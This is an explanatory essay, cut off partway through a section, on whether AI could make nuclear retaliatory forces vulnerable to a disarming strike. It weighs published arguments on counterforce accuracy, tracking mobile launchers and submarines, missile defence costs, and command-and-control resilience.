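# How AI Could Change Nuclear Deterrence by Making Retaliation Look Vulnerable

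## How nuclear retaliation deters, and what disarming a rival would take

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation so destructive that no gain could justify it. It works only if some of the defender's weapons would survive the attack and reach the attacker. States have met this condition for decades by hiding their missiles, moving them, burying them or sending them to sea.

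Advances in artificial intelligence (AI) have led analysts to ask whether those methods will keep working. Software that picks out patterns in sensor data might help a state find missiles and submarines that now survive by hiding. AI might also help it shoot down the missiles it failed to destroy, or win a conventional war so quickly that the loser's nuclear forces come under threat. Some analysts think such gains could let a state disarm a nuclear power. Others expect nuclear powers to remain able to retaliate, partly because the defender can adapt too. Still others worry most about a government that believes it can disarm a rival, whether or not it can.

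### Why a second strike deters

If one nuclear-armed state attacked another and destroyed all its nuclear weapons, it would not have to fear nuclear retaliation from the victim. But if the victim could still launch fifty warheads at the attacker's cities, its retaliation would ruin the attacker. Strategists call this retaliation a second strike, and they call it secure when enough weapons are sure to survive and the victim is sure to be able to use them. The weapons a state counts on for a second strike are its retaliatory forces.

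Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that a first strike would be suicidal so long as two nuclear powers can each still inflict unacceptable damage after an attack. For this to hold, a substantial part of each side's retaliatory forces must survive any attack the rival could mount and last through a long crisis or war.

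Having more warheads than the rival matters less. Sam Winter-Levy, Lalwani's co-author and a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes bargaining between nuclear powers as a contest of nerves, in which the side willing to run the greater risk tends to win. He puts the American economy at about fifteen times the size of Russia's, but the United States still cannot push Russia far on the issues it cares about most, because Russia can always raise the risk of nuclear escalation.

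Deterrence of this kind does not stop all fighting. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that analysts believe have nuclear missions, and both governments then worked to keep the conflict conventional. But a secure second strike does limit how much a stronger state can demand, so Lalwani and Winter-Levy think it will decide how much a lead in AI is worth. Without deterrence, the leading state could threaten and coerce nuclear-armed rivals, but with it, that state would have to temper its demands on them, however rich or well equipped it became.

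### Counterforce and stability

Counterforce means attacking an enemy's military forces, above all its nuclear weapons, rather than its cities. The most ambitious version is a disarming strike, or "splendid first strike", which destroys all or nearly all of the enemy's retaliatory forces in a first strike. A state with the more modest aim of damage limitation tries to destroy or intercept as many enemy weapons as it can, so that a nuclear war would do less harm at home. Both aims call for accurate missiles, good sensors and interceptors, so a rival cannot easily tell which aim a state has from the equipment it buys.

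Two kinds of stability depend on how safe retaliatory forces are. Crisis stability exists when neither side gains by striking first, even when war seems near. War can still happen in a stable crisis, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, notes that a state would start it deliberately because it saw its core interests at stake, not merely out of fear of being hit first. Arms-race stability exists when neither side feels driven to build more weapons to preserve its ability to retaliate.

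Missiles with several warheads can weaken stability both in a crisis and in peacetime. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, explains that one missile carrying independently aimed warheads can destroy missiles in as many as ten silos. Leaders whose best weapons sit in silos may therefore feel pressure in a crisis to fire before they lose them, and they have a reason to build more in peacetime.

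Launch on warning, one answer to that pressure, means firing missiles when sensors indicate an incoming attack, before it lands, so that the attacker hits empty silos. This leaves very little time to check the warning, because an intercontinental missile flies for roughly half an hour and a missile from a submarine close to the coast can arrive much sooner. Before launching, the United States and Russia would look for confirmation from two independent kinds of sensor. Even so, in 1983 the Soviet early-warning system showed an American attack that was not happening. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning a malfunction and reported it as one.

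The US Defense Department believes that China is moving towards launch on warning. It assesses that Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. But Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, think the new silos, satellites and drills could just as likely be meant to let China disperse its forces and fire quickly in a crisis, without a formal change of posture.

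### How five states protect their forces

Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026 appear below. "Deployed" warheads are on missiles or at bases with operational forces, and the others are in storage.

| State | Military stockpile | Deployed | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | Silos, mobile launchers, submarines, bombers |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | Silos, submarines, bombers |
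| China | 620 | about 34 | Tunnels, mobile launchers, silos, submarines |
| France | 290 | 280 | Submarines, aircraft |
| Britain | 225 | 120 | Submarines |

The nine nuclear-armed states together have about 9,745 warheads in their stockpiles. Between 2,100 and 2,200 are on missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

A silo protects its missile with concrete and steel, but any rival with satellites knows where it is. The United States has 400 Minuteman III missiles in silos and has cut each to a single warhead, so an attacker must use at least one warhead for each one it destroys. Russia has 324 intercontinental missiles, some in silos and some on trucks. Its 40 old Voevoda missiles can carry up to ten warheads each, which makes them far more tempting targets. China has built 320 silos in three desert fields, about three kilometres apart. The US Defense Department says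 China has probably loaded more than 100 of them, but Kristensen and colleagues found no sign of widespread loading in commercial satellite images. An attacker who could not tell which silos were full would have to strike them all.

Russia and China also put missiles on mobile launchers, large trucks that carry and fire them. Crews can hide the trucks under netting, under bridges or in tunnels, and they move often. China has about 130 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles. The United States has none because, according to Winter-Levy, the public would not accept nuclear weapons on its roads.

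China has traditionally kept nearly all its warheads in storage, apart from the missiles. This adds another layer of protection, but it is also a weakness because crews would have to join the two in a crisis. Kristensen and colleagues consider the arrangement workable, since a nuclear attack would probably follow weeks of tension or a conventional war. Because China's launchers are in tunnels across vast mountain areas, they also judge that even a large nuclear power could not prevent it from retaliating with at least some missiles. Much of the dispute over AI concerns how long this strong claim will remain true.

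Missile submarines are the hardest forces to find, and all five states have them. The United States has 14, which carry roughly 970 warheads, more than half of its deployed total. Russia has 13, with about 700 warheads deployed. China has six, and American officials say that they patrol almost continuously, though nobody has confirmed that they carry nuclear warheads on patrol. France assigns about 240 of its 290 warheads to four submarines. Britain's only nuclear force is its four submarines, and its secure second strike normally depends on the one it keeps at sea at all times, with about 40 warheads.

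An attacker's plan could therefore fail if it missed even one submarine. Winter-Levy writes that a submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. Kristensen and Korda's figures imply that a typical American one carries roughly 80 to 100, which is still more than a third of Britain's stockpile.

Bombers can leave their bases when a crisis begins, and leaders can recall them after take-off, which nobody can do with a missile. But they are easy to hit on the ground. In 2025 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, damaged several Russian strategic bombers with drones. Russia's fleet fell from about 67 aircraft to about 60, and it spread many of the rest among other airfields. The United States has about 300 weapons at its bomber bases and Russia has about 200. France can arm some 50 fighter aircraft with nuclear cruise missiles, and China has given around 20 bombers a nuclear role.

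### The end of New START

The United States and Russia, which have the largest of these forces, signed the New START treaty in 2010. It capped the long-range warheads that each could deploy and required them to exchange data, but it expired in February 2026 with no successor. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, attributes the failure to extend it mainly to Russia's war in Ukraine and to American worries that the US arsenal was too small to face China's growing arsenal as well as Russia's.

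Much of the treaty had stopped working earlier. Russia made its last declaration in September 2022, listing 1,549 strategic warheads on 540 missiles and bombers, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons* fact sheet. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two countries stopped exchanging this data in 2023. Both countries had agreed to keep to the treaty's limits until 2026, and now no limit applies.

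Russia and the United States could both add warheads without building new missiles. The Washington Times (2026) reports that a Russian increase would come mainly from modernised missiles that carry more warheads each, while the United States could load more onto existing launchers and reactivate empty ones. According to Kristensen and Korda's tables, the United States has about 1,300 missile warheads in storage that it could in principle put back on its land-based and submarine missiles, and the comparable Russian figure is a little over 400.

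These reserves matter to counterforce because an attacker needs at least one warhead for every silo and usually wants some to spare. A state might load its reserves only to make sure that enough warheads survive an attack. But its rival would see more warheads able to destroy silos and have less reliable data for judging why they were loaded.

### Three ways to defeat retaliation

According to Lalwani and Winter-Levy, a state could defeat a rival's second strike in three ways. It could destroy the rival's weapons before they launch. It could disable the rival's nuclear command and control system, meaning the sensors, networks, people and procedures that leaders use to detect an attack and order nuclear use. Or it could intercept the missiles the rival launches in reply.

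To disarm a rival, an attacker must find all of its nuclear weapons at nearly the same moment, including those on submarines and trucks, because a launcher located an hour ago may have moved. Each method of protection also requires a different method of attack, so being able to destroy silos doesn't help an attacker find submarines.

Disabling command and control looks easier, since a few leaders and networks direct hundreds of weapons, but states have prepared for that too. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order to launch. Experts disagree about how it functioned and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. But a rival that suspects such a system exists cannot assume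 that killing the leadership will prevent retaliation.

Interception need not be perfect if the strike has already done most of the work. An invented example shows how the methods combine. A state has 400 warheads. Its enemy strikes first and destroys 95 per cent of them, which leaves 20. The victim launches all 20, and the enemy's missile defence stops half:

400 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 10 warheads arrive.

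Now let the strike destroy 98 per cent and the defence stop 75 per cent:

400 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 2 warheads arrive.

Each improvement looks small or moderate alone. With the better strike and the old defence, 4 warheads get through, and with the better defence and the old strike, 5 do. Together, the improvements cut the number that arrive from 10 to 2. An attack on command and control would reduce retaliation further. If half the surviving crews in the original case never received an order, only 10 warheads would launch and 5 would arrive. Analysts disagree about whether a leader would attack if they expected 10 warheads, or even 2, to arrive in return.

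The country facing the strike can also change the result by building more warheads. With 800, it would get 4 through the better strike and the better defence, as many as its smaller arsenal would have before the rival improved its defence. A rival's sensors and interceptors can therefore undermine arms-race stability even if nobody ever uses them.

The example also assumes that each warhead survives or is destroyed separately, but warheads on the same submarine are lost together. If all 400 were on ten boats with 40 each, an average of 20 survivors could mean an even chance that one boat escapes and an even chance that none does. With a defence that stops half the warheads launched, the attacker would then face an even chance of no retaliation and an even chance of 20 warheads getting through, which still averages 10.

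### Where AI could change the sum

The threat to retaliation comes largely from AI used in three places outside the launch decision. Most people picture a machine that decides on its own to launch. Perry World House points out that governments have found this fairly easy to disavow, though they have made no formal commitments. Kristensen and Korda report that outside experts assume nuclear forces now use AI mainly for support work, such as predicting maintenance needs and running training simulators.

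One is interpreting sensor data. Drones, satellites, underwater microphones and intercepted signals produce more information than people can sort quickly. Algorithms might combine these sources fast enough to follow a mobile launcher in near real time, or detect a submarine's faint trace amid the background noise of the sea. In the invented example, this would raise the 95 per cent figure.

AI could also guide missile defences. A defender has minutes to tell warheads from decoys in flight and assign interceptors to the warheads. Better software might help it stop a larger share of them, but only if the sensors can detect a difference between warheads and decoys.

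AI could also affect deterrence through conventional war, where armies want it to help them choose targets and coordinate forces faster than the enemy can respond. A state might use that advantage to attack launchers, radars or command posts without firing a nuclear weapon. A faster war could be dangerous even without such attacks. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes a government that fears losing too quickly to make a reasoned decision about nuclear use. It might adopt launch on warning or authorize commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, and either choice would make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

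### What a state can do and what it believes it can do

A real government would have to guess every percentage in the invented example. No state has ever tried to disarm another nuclear power, so there is no measured success rate. Exercises and simulations help, but planners are least likely to have tested against the enemy's best hiding places and decoys.

Either side could misjudge the attacker's ability to disarm the defender. An attacker might overrate its sensors and strike, expecting two warheads in retaliation but receiving forty. A defender might overrate the attacker's sensors and adopt launch on warning against a threat that does not exist. It might also underrate a real threat and leave its forces exposed, in which case deterrence would last only until the attacker's leaders learned that they could destroy those forces.

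New technology makes such errors more likely at some times than at others. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* distinguishes a technology's actual effectiveness from its perceived effectiveness. Early on there is often a "hype period", when users trust a system more than its performance deserves and stop looking for its mistakes. Later there can be a "trust gap", when the system works better than its users think. According to the article, there is still too little evidence on AI in nuclear forces to reach an empirical conclusion.

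Lalwani asks whether the president would accept without question, or doubt, a claim from advisers that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. He might attack if he believed the system, even if it were wrong, or hold back if he doubted it, even if it were right. Chinese leaders, who could not inspect the system either, would have to guess what he believed when deciding how ready to keep their own missiles.

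## The view that AI could make a disarming strike possible

The argument that nuclear forces are losing their protection is older than today's AI systems. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017), political scientists at Georgetown University and Dartmouth College, argued that new technology was making it harder for states to hide and protect their nuclear weapons. They wrote mainly about accurate missiles and better sensors. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026), who works on AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, draws on their work and expects AI to make the equipment for a disarming strike cheap enough to build.

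### Accuracy against silos

Lieber and Press think that accurate missiles can now destroy hardened silos and that better sensors make nuclear forces harder to hide. Russia and the United States have also cut their arsenals since the Cold War, which leaves an attacker fewer targets.

A silo can protect its missile from a nuclear explosion some distance away, but not from one very close by. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, the Belfer Center's policy brief on the two scholars' article, estimates that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance in 2017. It attributes the increase to missiles that steer better and submarines that can determine their own position more exactly. Submarine missiles that could once threaten only cities and other soft targets can now threaten silos too.

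According to *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (Press, 2023), the median miss distance of the land-based Minuteman III missile fell from 183 metres in 1985 to about 120 metres. Two of its warheads aimed at one Russian silo had a 79 per cent chance of destroying it in 1985 and would have about a 96 per cent chance now. These odds don't account for a newer fuze, which Press says helps about as much as a 40 per cent gain in accuracy.

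If each warhead has the same chance p of destroying a silo, and failures are independent, n warheads destroy it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 96 per cent chance with two warheads implies that p is 80 per cent, and a third warhead would raise the total to 99.2 per cent. Against China's 320 silos, two warheads per silo would leave about 67 intact at the 1985 odds and about 13 at today's. Three per silo would leave about 3, but the attacker would use 960 warheads, more than half of those the United States has deployed. Assuming independent failures also overstates the attacker's chances, because a fault shared by all the warheads could make every shot at a silo fail.

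Planners used to avoid sending a third warhead at a silo because the explosion of one can destroy or deflect those behind it, a problem they call fratricide. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, explains that accuracy removes most of this problem. A modern warhead that arrives and explodes will almost certainly destroy the silo, so it doesn't matter if the explosion ruins the next one. If the warhead fails in flight, there is no explosion to stop the next one. Press thinks this change has made complete disarming strikes against large numbers of targets possible for the first time since the 1950s.

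Lieber and Press (2016) recall in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* that their 2006 model of the hardest case, an American first strike on Russia, suggested that the strike could destroy Russia's arsenal. According to Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the modeled strike needed 2,890 warheads for 799 targets. That is more than the United States now has deployed, so it would have to load some from storage or rely on better accuracy to need fewer.

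### Smaller warheads and fewer deaths

Leaders might refuse to launch even a disarming strike they expected to succeed if it would kill millions of civilians. Lieber and Press argue that accuracy also weakens this restraint, because more accurate missiles can use smaller warheads. The distance at which a warhead can destroy a silo grows with the cube root of its explosive yield, so a missile that lands twice as close needs only (1/2)³, or one-eighth, of the yield. Press estimates that the miss distance of American missiles has roughly halved twice since 1985, which would allow one sixty-fourth of the yield. A warhead of about 5 kilotons could then be as effective against a silo as one of 335 kilotons.

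A small warhead can also destroy a silo by exploding above the ground, which creates little or no fallout. Reducing fallout could save more lives than reducing the blast. Pimpale cites a 1986 study of an attack on American silos with half-megaton warheads exploding at ground level, which estimated 100,000 to 200,000 deaths from the immediate blast and 2.2 to 14.9 million from fallout. He thinks 0.3-kiloton warheads landing within 10 to 15 metres of their targets could cut the toll to tens of thousands.

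That figure is his own rough estimate, and it fits remote silos best. The 1986 study also estimated 4.2 to 6.7 million blast deaths from strikes on bomber bases, many of which are closer to cities. For mobile launchers, Lieber and Press themselves point out that a nuclear weapon's larger blast gives an attacker a margin for error when a target has moved since it was last seen. An attacker who chose the smallest warheads to spare civilians would give up much of that margin.

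In 2016 Lieber and Press thought conventional bombs were too weak to be reliable against silos. The most powerful one had the force of 3 to 5 tons of TNT, compared with about 300 tons for the least powerful American nuclear weapon. By 2023 Press expected that states would soon be able to attack nuclear forces mostly with conventional weapons. He concludes that equal cuts in warheads used to reduce both the number of targets and the weapons available to hit them, but could now leave two small arsenals facing conventional missiles that no treaty limits.

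### Concealment and its limits

Sensors have improved too. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great trouble finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Press lists advances since then, such as radar satellites that can follow moving vehicles, drones that can watch an area for long periods, and AI that picks out faint targets in the data. He objects to analysts who test each sensor alone and judge it inadequate, because a state would use many sensors together and spend years in peacetime learning its rival's routes and habits.

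Ludvik, a security scholar at Charles University in Prague, accepts the trend but finds this part of the case less secure. Lieber and Press's calculations are much firmer for silos than for weapons that survive by hiding. Because navies keep their present abilities secret, Lieber and Press had to rely on evidence that the United States tracked Soviet submarines during the Cold War. Their mapping of mobile launchers covered North Korea's roads, and they admit in a footnote that the results do not carry over to countries as big as Russia and China.

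They also do not claim that every nuclear power is now open to attack. Press believes a state can still protect its retaliatory forces without launch on warning or a large build-up, provided it combines mobile and hardened weapons. But that takes money and care, so the Belfer Center brief predicts a widening gap between strong and weak nuclear powers.

### Pimpale's six requirements

Pimpale starts with what an attacker would have to do at nearly the same time. He thinks cost, not physics, has kept each requirement out of reach.

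| Requirement | What could make it achievable, according to Pimpale |
|---|---|
| Suppress launch on warning | Fast missiles from nearby submarines, cyber attacks |
| Find and destroy submarines | Radar and laser satellites, underwater drones |
| Find and destroy mobile launchers | Radar satellites |
| Destroy all silos | Faster and more accurate missiles |
| Stop the missiles that survive | Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit |
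| Overcome the taboo on nuclear use | Low-yield warheads that cause little fallout |

He expects that by the mid-2030s AI will do most of the software, design and paperwork behind military hardware, so that one engineer can do the work of many. He estimates that this could cut the cost of developing and making the equipment to about a tenth, even without better robots. He thinks only the United States and China have the AI industries and budgets to try it. He also thinks a big lead in AI would matter more than AI itself, because the rival's costs must stay high.

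### Reversing the cost-exchange ratio

The cost-exchange ratio compares the cost of stopping a weapon with the cost of adding one. In Pimpale's example, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million. If the threatened state adds 100 missiles for $100 million, its rival must spend $1 billion on interceptors, so the threatened state can always afford to outbuild the defence. But if the price of an interceptor falls to $100,000, the rival can counter the same 100 missiles for $10 million. The threatened state would then run out of money before its rival if it tried to restore its security by building more missiles.

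A fall in an interceptor's price from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold reduction, but Pimpale's general forecast is a tenfold one. A tenfold reduction would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same price as the missile, and neither side would have a cost advantage. If AI also made the threatened state's missiles ten times cheaper, each interceptor would again cost ten times as much as a missile.

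His example also assumes that every interceptor hits. Each American interceptor now has about a 55 per cent chance of hitting its warhead, so a defender would need to fire four for a 96 per cent chance. At $100,000 each, four interceptors would still cost only $400,000. But if the missile released four warheads before the interceptors reached it, the defender would need 16 interceptors, which would cost $1.6 million, more than the missile.

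Pimpale would avoid this by using orbiting interceptors to hit missiles soon after launch. The ratio looks much worse with this approach, because most of the interceptors are on the wrong side of the Earth at any given moment. In his longer post, he estimates that stopping one missile takes about 10,000 interceptors, and that stopping ten fired from the same place takes 100,000. He prices the larger system at about $20 billion, or about $2 billion per missile. He thinks this is acceptable because the first strike would leave few missiles to stop and the United States spends more than $800 billion a year on defence. This is a reasonable answer, but it depends on the attacker being rich enough to tolerate a very poor ratio, not on AI having reversed it.

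### How much AI could save

To estimate how much of a rocket's price comes from intellectual work rather than physical production, Pimpale looks at the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development, 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales, and the remaining 31 to 51 per cent on making and launching what they sell.

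If AI made all research, development and administration free, even the propellant and test equipment that some of that money now buys, the companies would still have to make and launch their rockets. Their costs would fall to between a third and a half of today's level. To reach a tenth, they would also have to cut those remaining costs by roughly 70 to 80 per cent.

Pimpale replies that manufacturing costs also include a lot of intellectual labour, much of it done by suppliers. A star tracker, which shows a satellite's orientation, can cost more than $100,000, but its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference pays for design and testing, which the maker can spread over only a few sales. AI could plausibly cut such prices a great deal. But a state that ordered 100,000 interceptors would spread the design cost over all of them anyway, so AI would save less on each one. A rival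 without an AI lead could get the same saving by building in bulk. Pimpale suspects that a company like SpaceX could make today's American interceptor for about a quarter of the price without help from AI research.

His other evidence is indirect. A 2021 study by Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and co-authors ranked aerospace manufacturing at the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI, around the same level as real estate. Exposure indicates how much of an industry's work AI might affect, not how far its prices will fall. Pimpale also mentions that Anthropic trains its models in electrical engineering and demonstrated their 3D modelling when it launched Claude Fable 5. These are signs of progress in design, but they don't measure the cost of a finished part. He calls automated hardware design "more speculative" than automated programming because current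 systems often make mistakes about physical objects.

Some costs hardly depend on design. An American ground-based interceptor cost about $70 million in 2011, and Pimpale thinks AI could bring that down to about $3 million. But each one sits in a silo that costs about $21 million, mostly for manual labour and materials. The combined cost would therefore fall from $91 million to $24 million, or by about three-quarters, compared with 96 per cent for the interceptor alone. Pimpale suggests housing many interceptors together to share the cost.

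The orbiting system has similar limits. Pimpale's figure of $100,000 per interceptor comes from his own guess of $50,000 to $200,000, and he says the chips and optics inside won't easily get cheaper. Half of his $20 billion is for launches, at $100 a kilogram. At today's price of about $1,600 a kilogram, the launches alone would cost $160 billion. He expects launch prices to fall because SpaceX will reuse its Starship rocket, so the saving doesn't depend on AI. Any country that could build or hire such rockets could also launch at the lower price.

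AI may cut the cost of a missile defence more easily than the time needed to build it. Pimpale concedes that engineers would still have to run experiments, which would set the pace however quickly AI produced designs. Factories also depend on know-how that nobody has written down. He expects production lines and launch rates, rather than design, to determine how soon a missile defence is ready, and he estimates that building one would take three to five years. An attacker would have to keep its lead for that long. He puts the present American lead in AI at about seven months, though he thinks a lead could grow once AI helps to improve itself.

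### Launch on warning and the problem of secrecy

The silo calculations do not apply if a state launches its missiles on warning, before the attack reaches the silos. Pimpale explains that to fire in time, the state must detect the attack, report it to its leaders, assess the report, send the order and get the missiles clear of their silos. To prevent the launch, an attacker needs to delay only one of these steps for long enough.

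Missiles launched on a low, flat path from submarines near the coast could reach targets 2,000 kilometres away in about 10 minutes. In their 2006 scenario, Lieber and Press supposed that Russian leaders would need at least 15 minutes to understand the attack and decide on a reply. AI might help an attacker by finding flaws in the software of warning networks, though Pimpale admits that the success of such attacks is hard to guarantee and that a state which noticed one might raise its alert. He thinks delaying the retaliatory launch depends less on AI than any other part of the plan. He also suspects that leaders would wait for at least one explosion before retaliating in full. An attacker relying on that guess would risk its cities, and since 2024 Russia's stated policy has allowed nuclear use on reliable information about a massive air and space attack crossing the border.

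Pimpale thinks the most feasible strike would come without warning in peacetime, when most submarines are in port and the mobile launchers are in their garrisons. Only a few submarines would then be hard to find. But he says missile defence makes the plan viable, and that nobody could disguise large fields of ground-based interceptors or a system built to shoot down missiles from orbit. The target would see these defences being built for years, and could use that time to keep more submarines at sea, spread out its launchers and prepare to launch on warning, which would make a peacetime strike harder.

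He replies that the state with better AI could counter each of these moves faster than its rival could make them. That may be true of software and design, but it is much less convincing for factories and launch pads, where he says AI helps least.

### When the limit is physics

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, consider a claim by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that superintelligent AI could find a rival's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. They write that if he is right, the first country to develop AGI could become the only nuclear power and dictate terms to everyone else.

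Goldstein and Salib are unsure that Pimpale is right. Nuclear weapons are old and fairly simple machines, and Goldstein and Salib say that they are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly. They find it more plausible that someone could hack the systems that transmit launch orders. They also disagree with Pimpale about what makes submarines hard to find. If the obstacle is cost, cheap satellites and drones would eventually overcome it. But Goldstein and Salib think that physics limits how much useful information, such as engine noise, can travel through churning seawater. If so, even a clever system with any number of sensors couldn't recover a signal that never reached them.

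Goldstein and Salib also expect threatened states to respond in ways that cheaper hardware could not easily defeat. A government that feared the assassination of its leaders could give more people the authority to launch. It could build a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the order. It could even threaten to explode a hidden stockpile on its own territory, in the hope that the damage to the climate would deter everyone. Interceptors would be useless against that threat because there would be no missile to stop. Goldstein and Salib consider all these measures extremely dangerous because each would make an accidental or unauthorised nuclear launch more likely.

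## The view that retaliation will survive AI

In the *Foreign Affairs* article *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, Lalwani and Winter-Levy argue that a nuclear power could still retaliate even if AI improved every sensor, missile and interceptor. They defended this argument in an interview with 80,000 Hours. They think an attacker would have to destroy every kind of nuclear force almost simultaneously, without having rehearsed the attack, while the defender could hide its weapons more cheaply than the attacker could search for them. If the attack failed even slightly, the surviving weapons could still ruin the attacker.

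Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), each of two states could destroy the other's society even after absorbing a nuclear attack. *The End of MAD?* (Glaser, 2025) introduces a set of articles in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* on whether new technology could end that condition. The articles treat mobile missiles, submarines, missile defence, and command and control as separate problems. The project was prompted by recent research suggesting that it was becoming more feasible for a state to limit the damage an enemy's nuclear weapons could do. Overall, Glaser instead judges American prospects for doing so to be "poor and declining".

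### Every kind of force at once

The attacker's first explosions would end any surprise. Surviving crews could scatter their trucks or fire their missiles, so the attacker would have little time to find whatever it missed. Winter-Levy compares the search for submarines to finding every needle in a haystack at the same moment, when the needles were designed to be hard to find. Lalwani says an attacker would have minutes or hours to find all the mobile launchers deep inside enemy territory, while the defender did everything it could to interfere with the attacker's sensors.

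When an attacker must destroy many targets, even a small chance of missing each one can make it likely that some survive. Suppose an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of finding and destroying each of China's roughly 130 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles, and that each attempt is independent. Its chance of destroying them all is 0.99¹³⁰, or about 27 per cent. To raise that to 90 per cent, it would need a success rate of about 99.92 per cent against each launcher. If it also had a 90 per cent chance of destroying all the silos and the same chance of destroying all the submarines, its chance of destroying all three forces would be 0.9³, or 73 per cent.

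As with warheads that share a submarine, failures in a real attack would probably come in groups, because a hiding technique that fooled the attacker's software once might fool it many times. That would make complete success more likely than calculated, but a failed attack might leave dozens of launchers intact instead of one or two.

Pimpale expects AI to make all his requirements cheaper to meet together, so the need to meet them all at once does not refute his argument. That need helps explain why his plan relies so heavily on missile defence, the only part that can make up for the others' misses.

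An attacker might try to avoid some of this work by cutting the networks that carry launch orders. Lalwani says the American network has more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, radars and command centres. Some states' command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. AI is little help against these bunkers because the difficulty is destroying them, not finding them. Britain has also prepared for the loss of its government. If a submarine's commander concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country, he opens a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which may tell him to fire.

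Winter-Levy regards cyber attack as the most plausible way for AI to weaken command and control, and also the hardest to assess. He suggests an attack might only delay an order to retaliate, but even that could give the attacker more time to find missile trucks and submarines. AI would also help the defender find and repair flaws in its networks, and nobody knows which side would gain more.

### An attack nobody can rehearse

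An attacker would also have to rely on malware it had never used against the real target. If it tested the malware there, Winter-Levy says, the victim might mistake the test for the start of a first strike. The attacker could test the malware on a copy of the network instead, but the copy would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a closely guarded system. To stay ready to strike, the attacker might also need access to the real network for months or years, during which the victim could discover the intrusion.

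Loss (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?*, makes a similar argument about software that identifies launchers in images. A program that finds every launcher in a simulation may still fail on a vehicle, season or disguise missing from its training data. Only an attack would test it fully, and that attack could start a nuclear war. Loss also lists weaknesses in the image-recognition software of 2019. Newer systems may have overcome some of these, but his argument about testing doesn't depend on them.

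But a state can rehearse part of the attack. Over years of peacetime, it can predict where a real launcher will go next, watch where it goes, and count the wrong predictions. The US Navy practiced this way against Soviet submarines. Winter-Levy says it was quite good at tracking them for part of the Cold War, though never good enough for a disarming strike. Such practice could give a government evidence of how well it can find weapons on an ordinary day, but much weaker evidence of how well it could find them in a crisis, when crews might hide differently.

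Leaders may also refuse to use an advantage they have. Winter-Levy points out that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons, partly because American leaders thought the public would not tolerate it. However, Loss cites the journalist Fred Kaplan's account of American leaders discussing a first strike on Soviet nuclear forces during the 1961 Berlin crisis.

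### Whether the defender can keep up

A defender needs only to leave the attacker in doubt, and Lalwani and Winter-Levy think it can do that without matching the attacker's technology, for example by putting netting over roads, building decoys or making its launchers drive faster. They expect threatened states to adapt, as nuclear powers have done for 80 years, but they don't claim that every state will adapt in time, especially if AI advances very fast.

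Austin Long, a scholar of nuclear strategy, argues that theorists of MAD have taken the defender's ability to adapt too much for granted. In *Variable MADness* (2025), a post on his blog Strategic Simplicity, he says MAD depends on how well a state's economy and institutions suit the arms competition it is in, as well as on the nature of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union was well suited to producing large numbers of missiles in the 1950s and 1960s, but was much worse at the later competition in quiet submarines, stealth and electronic intelligence.

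By the mid-1980s the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union had been spending 16 to 18 per cent of its economic output on defence since at least the late 1970s, probably at least double the American share. Yet it still could not threaten American missile submarines, and its own remained vulnerable even in protected waters near the Soviet coast. Long and Brendan Green found archival evidence that Soviet leaders feared losing their ability to retaliate. Long thinks MAD may have ended by the last years of the Cold War.

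A reader of the post objected that the Soviet Union could easily have maintained MAD. In this reader's view, Soviet leaders were straining to match the United States weapon for weapon, which was much harder, and feared that Washington would come to believe it could win a nuclear war. Either account would explain why the Soviet government was frightened and overstretched, so its fear alone cannot show whether its second strike was really in danger.

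States today differ in how well they do on Long's test. China is far better placed than the late Soviet Union was, since it has a large industrial economy and has recently built hundreds of silos. Russia has a much smaller economy than the United States, but it already has thousands of warheads and needs only to keep enough of them safe. Poor states with few weapons do worst.

### Using AI to deceive

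AI could help the defender hide as well as the attacker search. Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, develops this argument in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). He doubts that more sensors and better software will ever let a state see everything on the battlefield. According to Karadeniz's (2025) review, Geist attributes this limit to the problem of reasoning under uncertainty. Sensors provide evidence about what is there, and an enemy can tamper with it.

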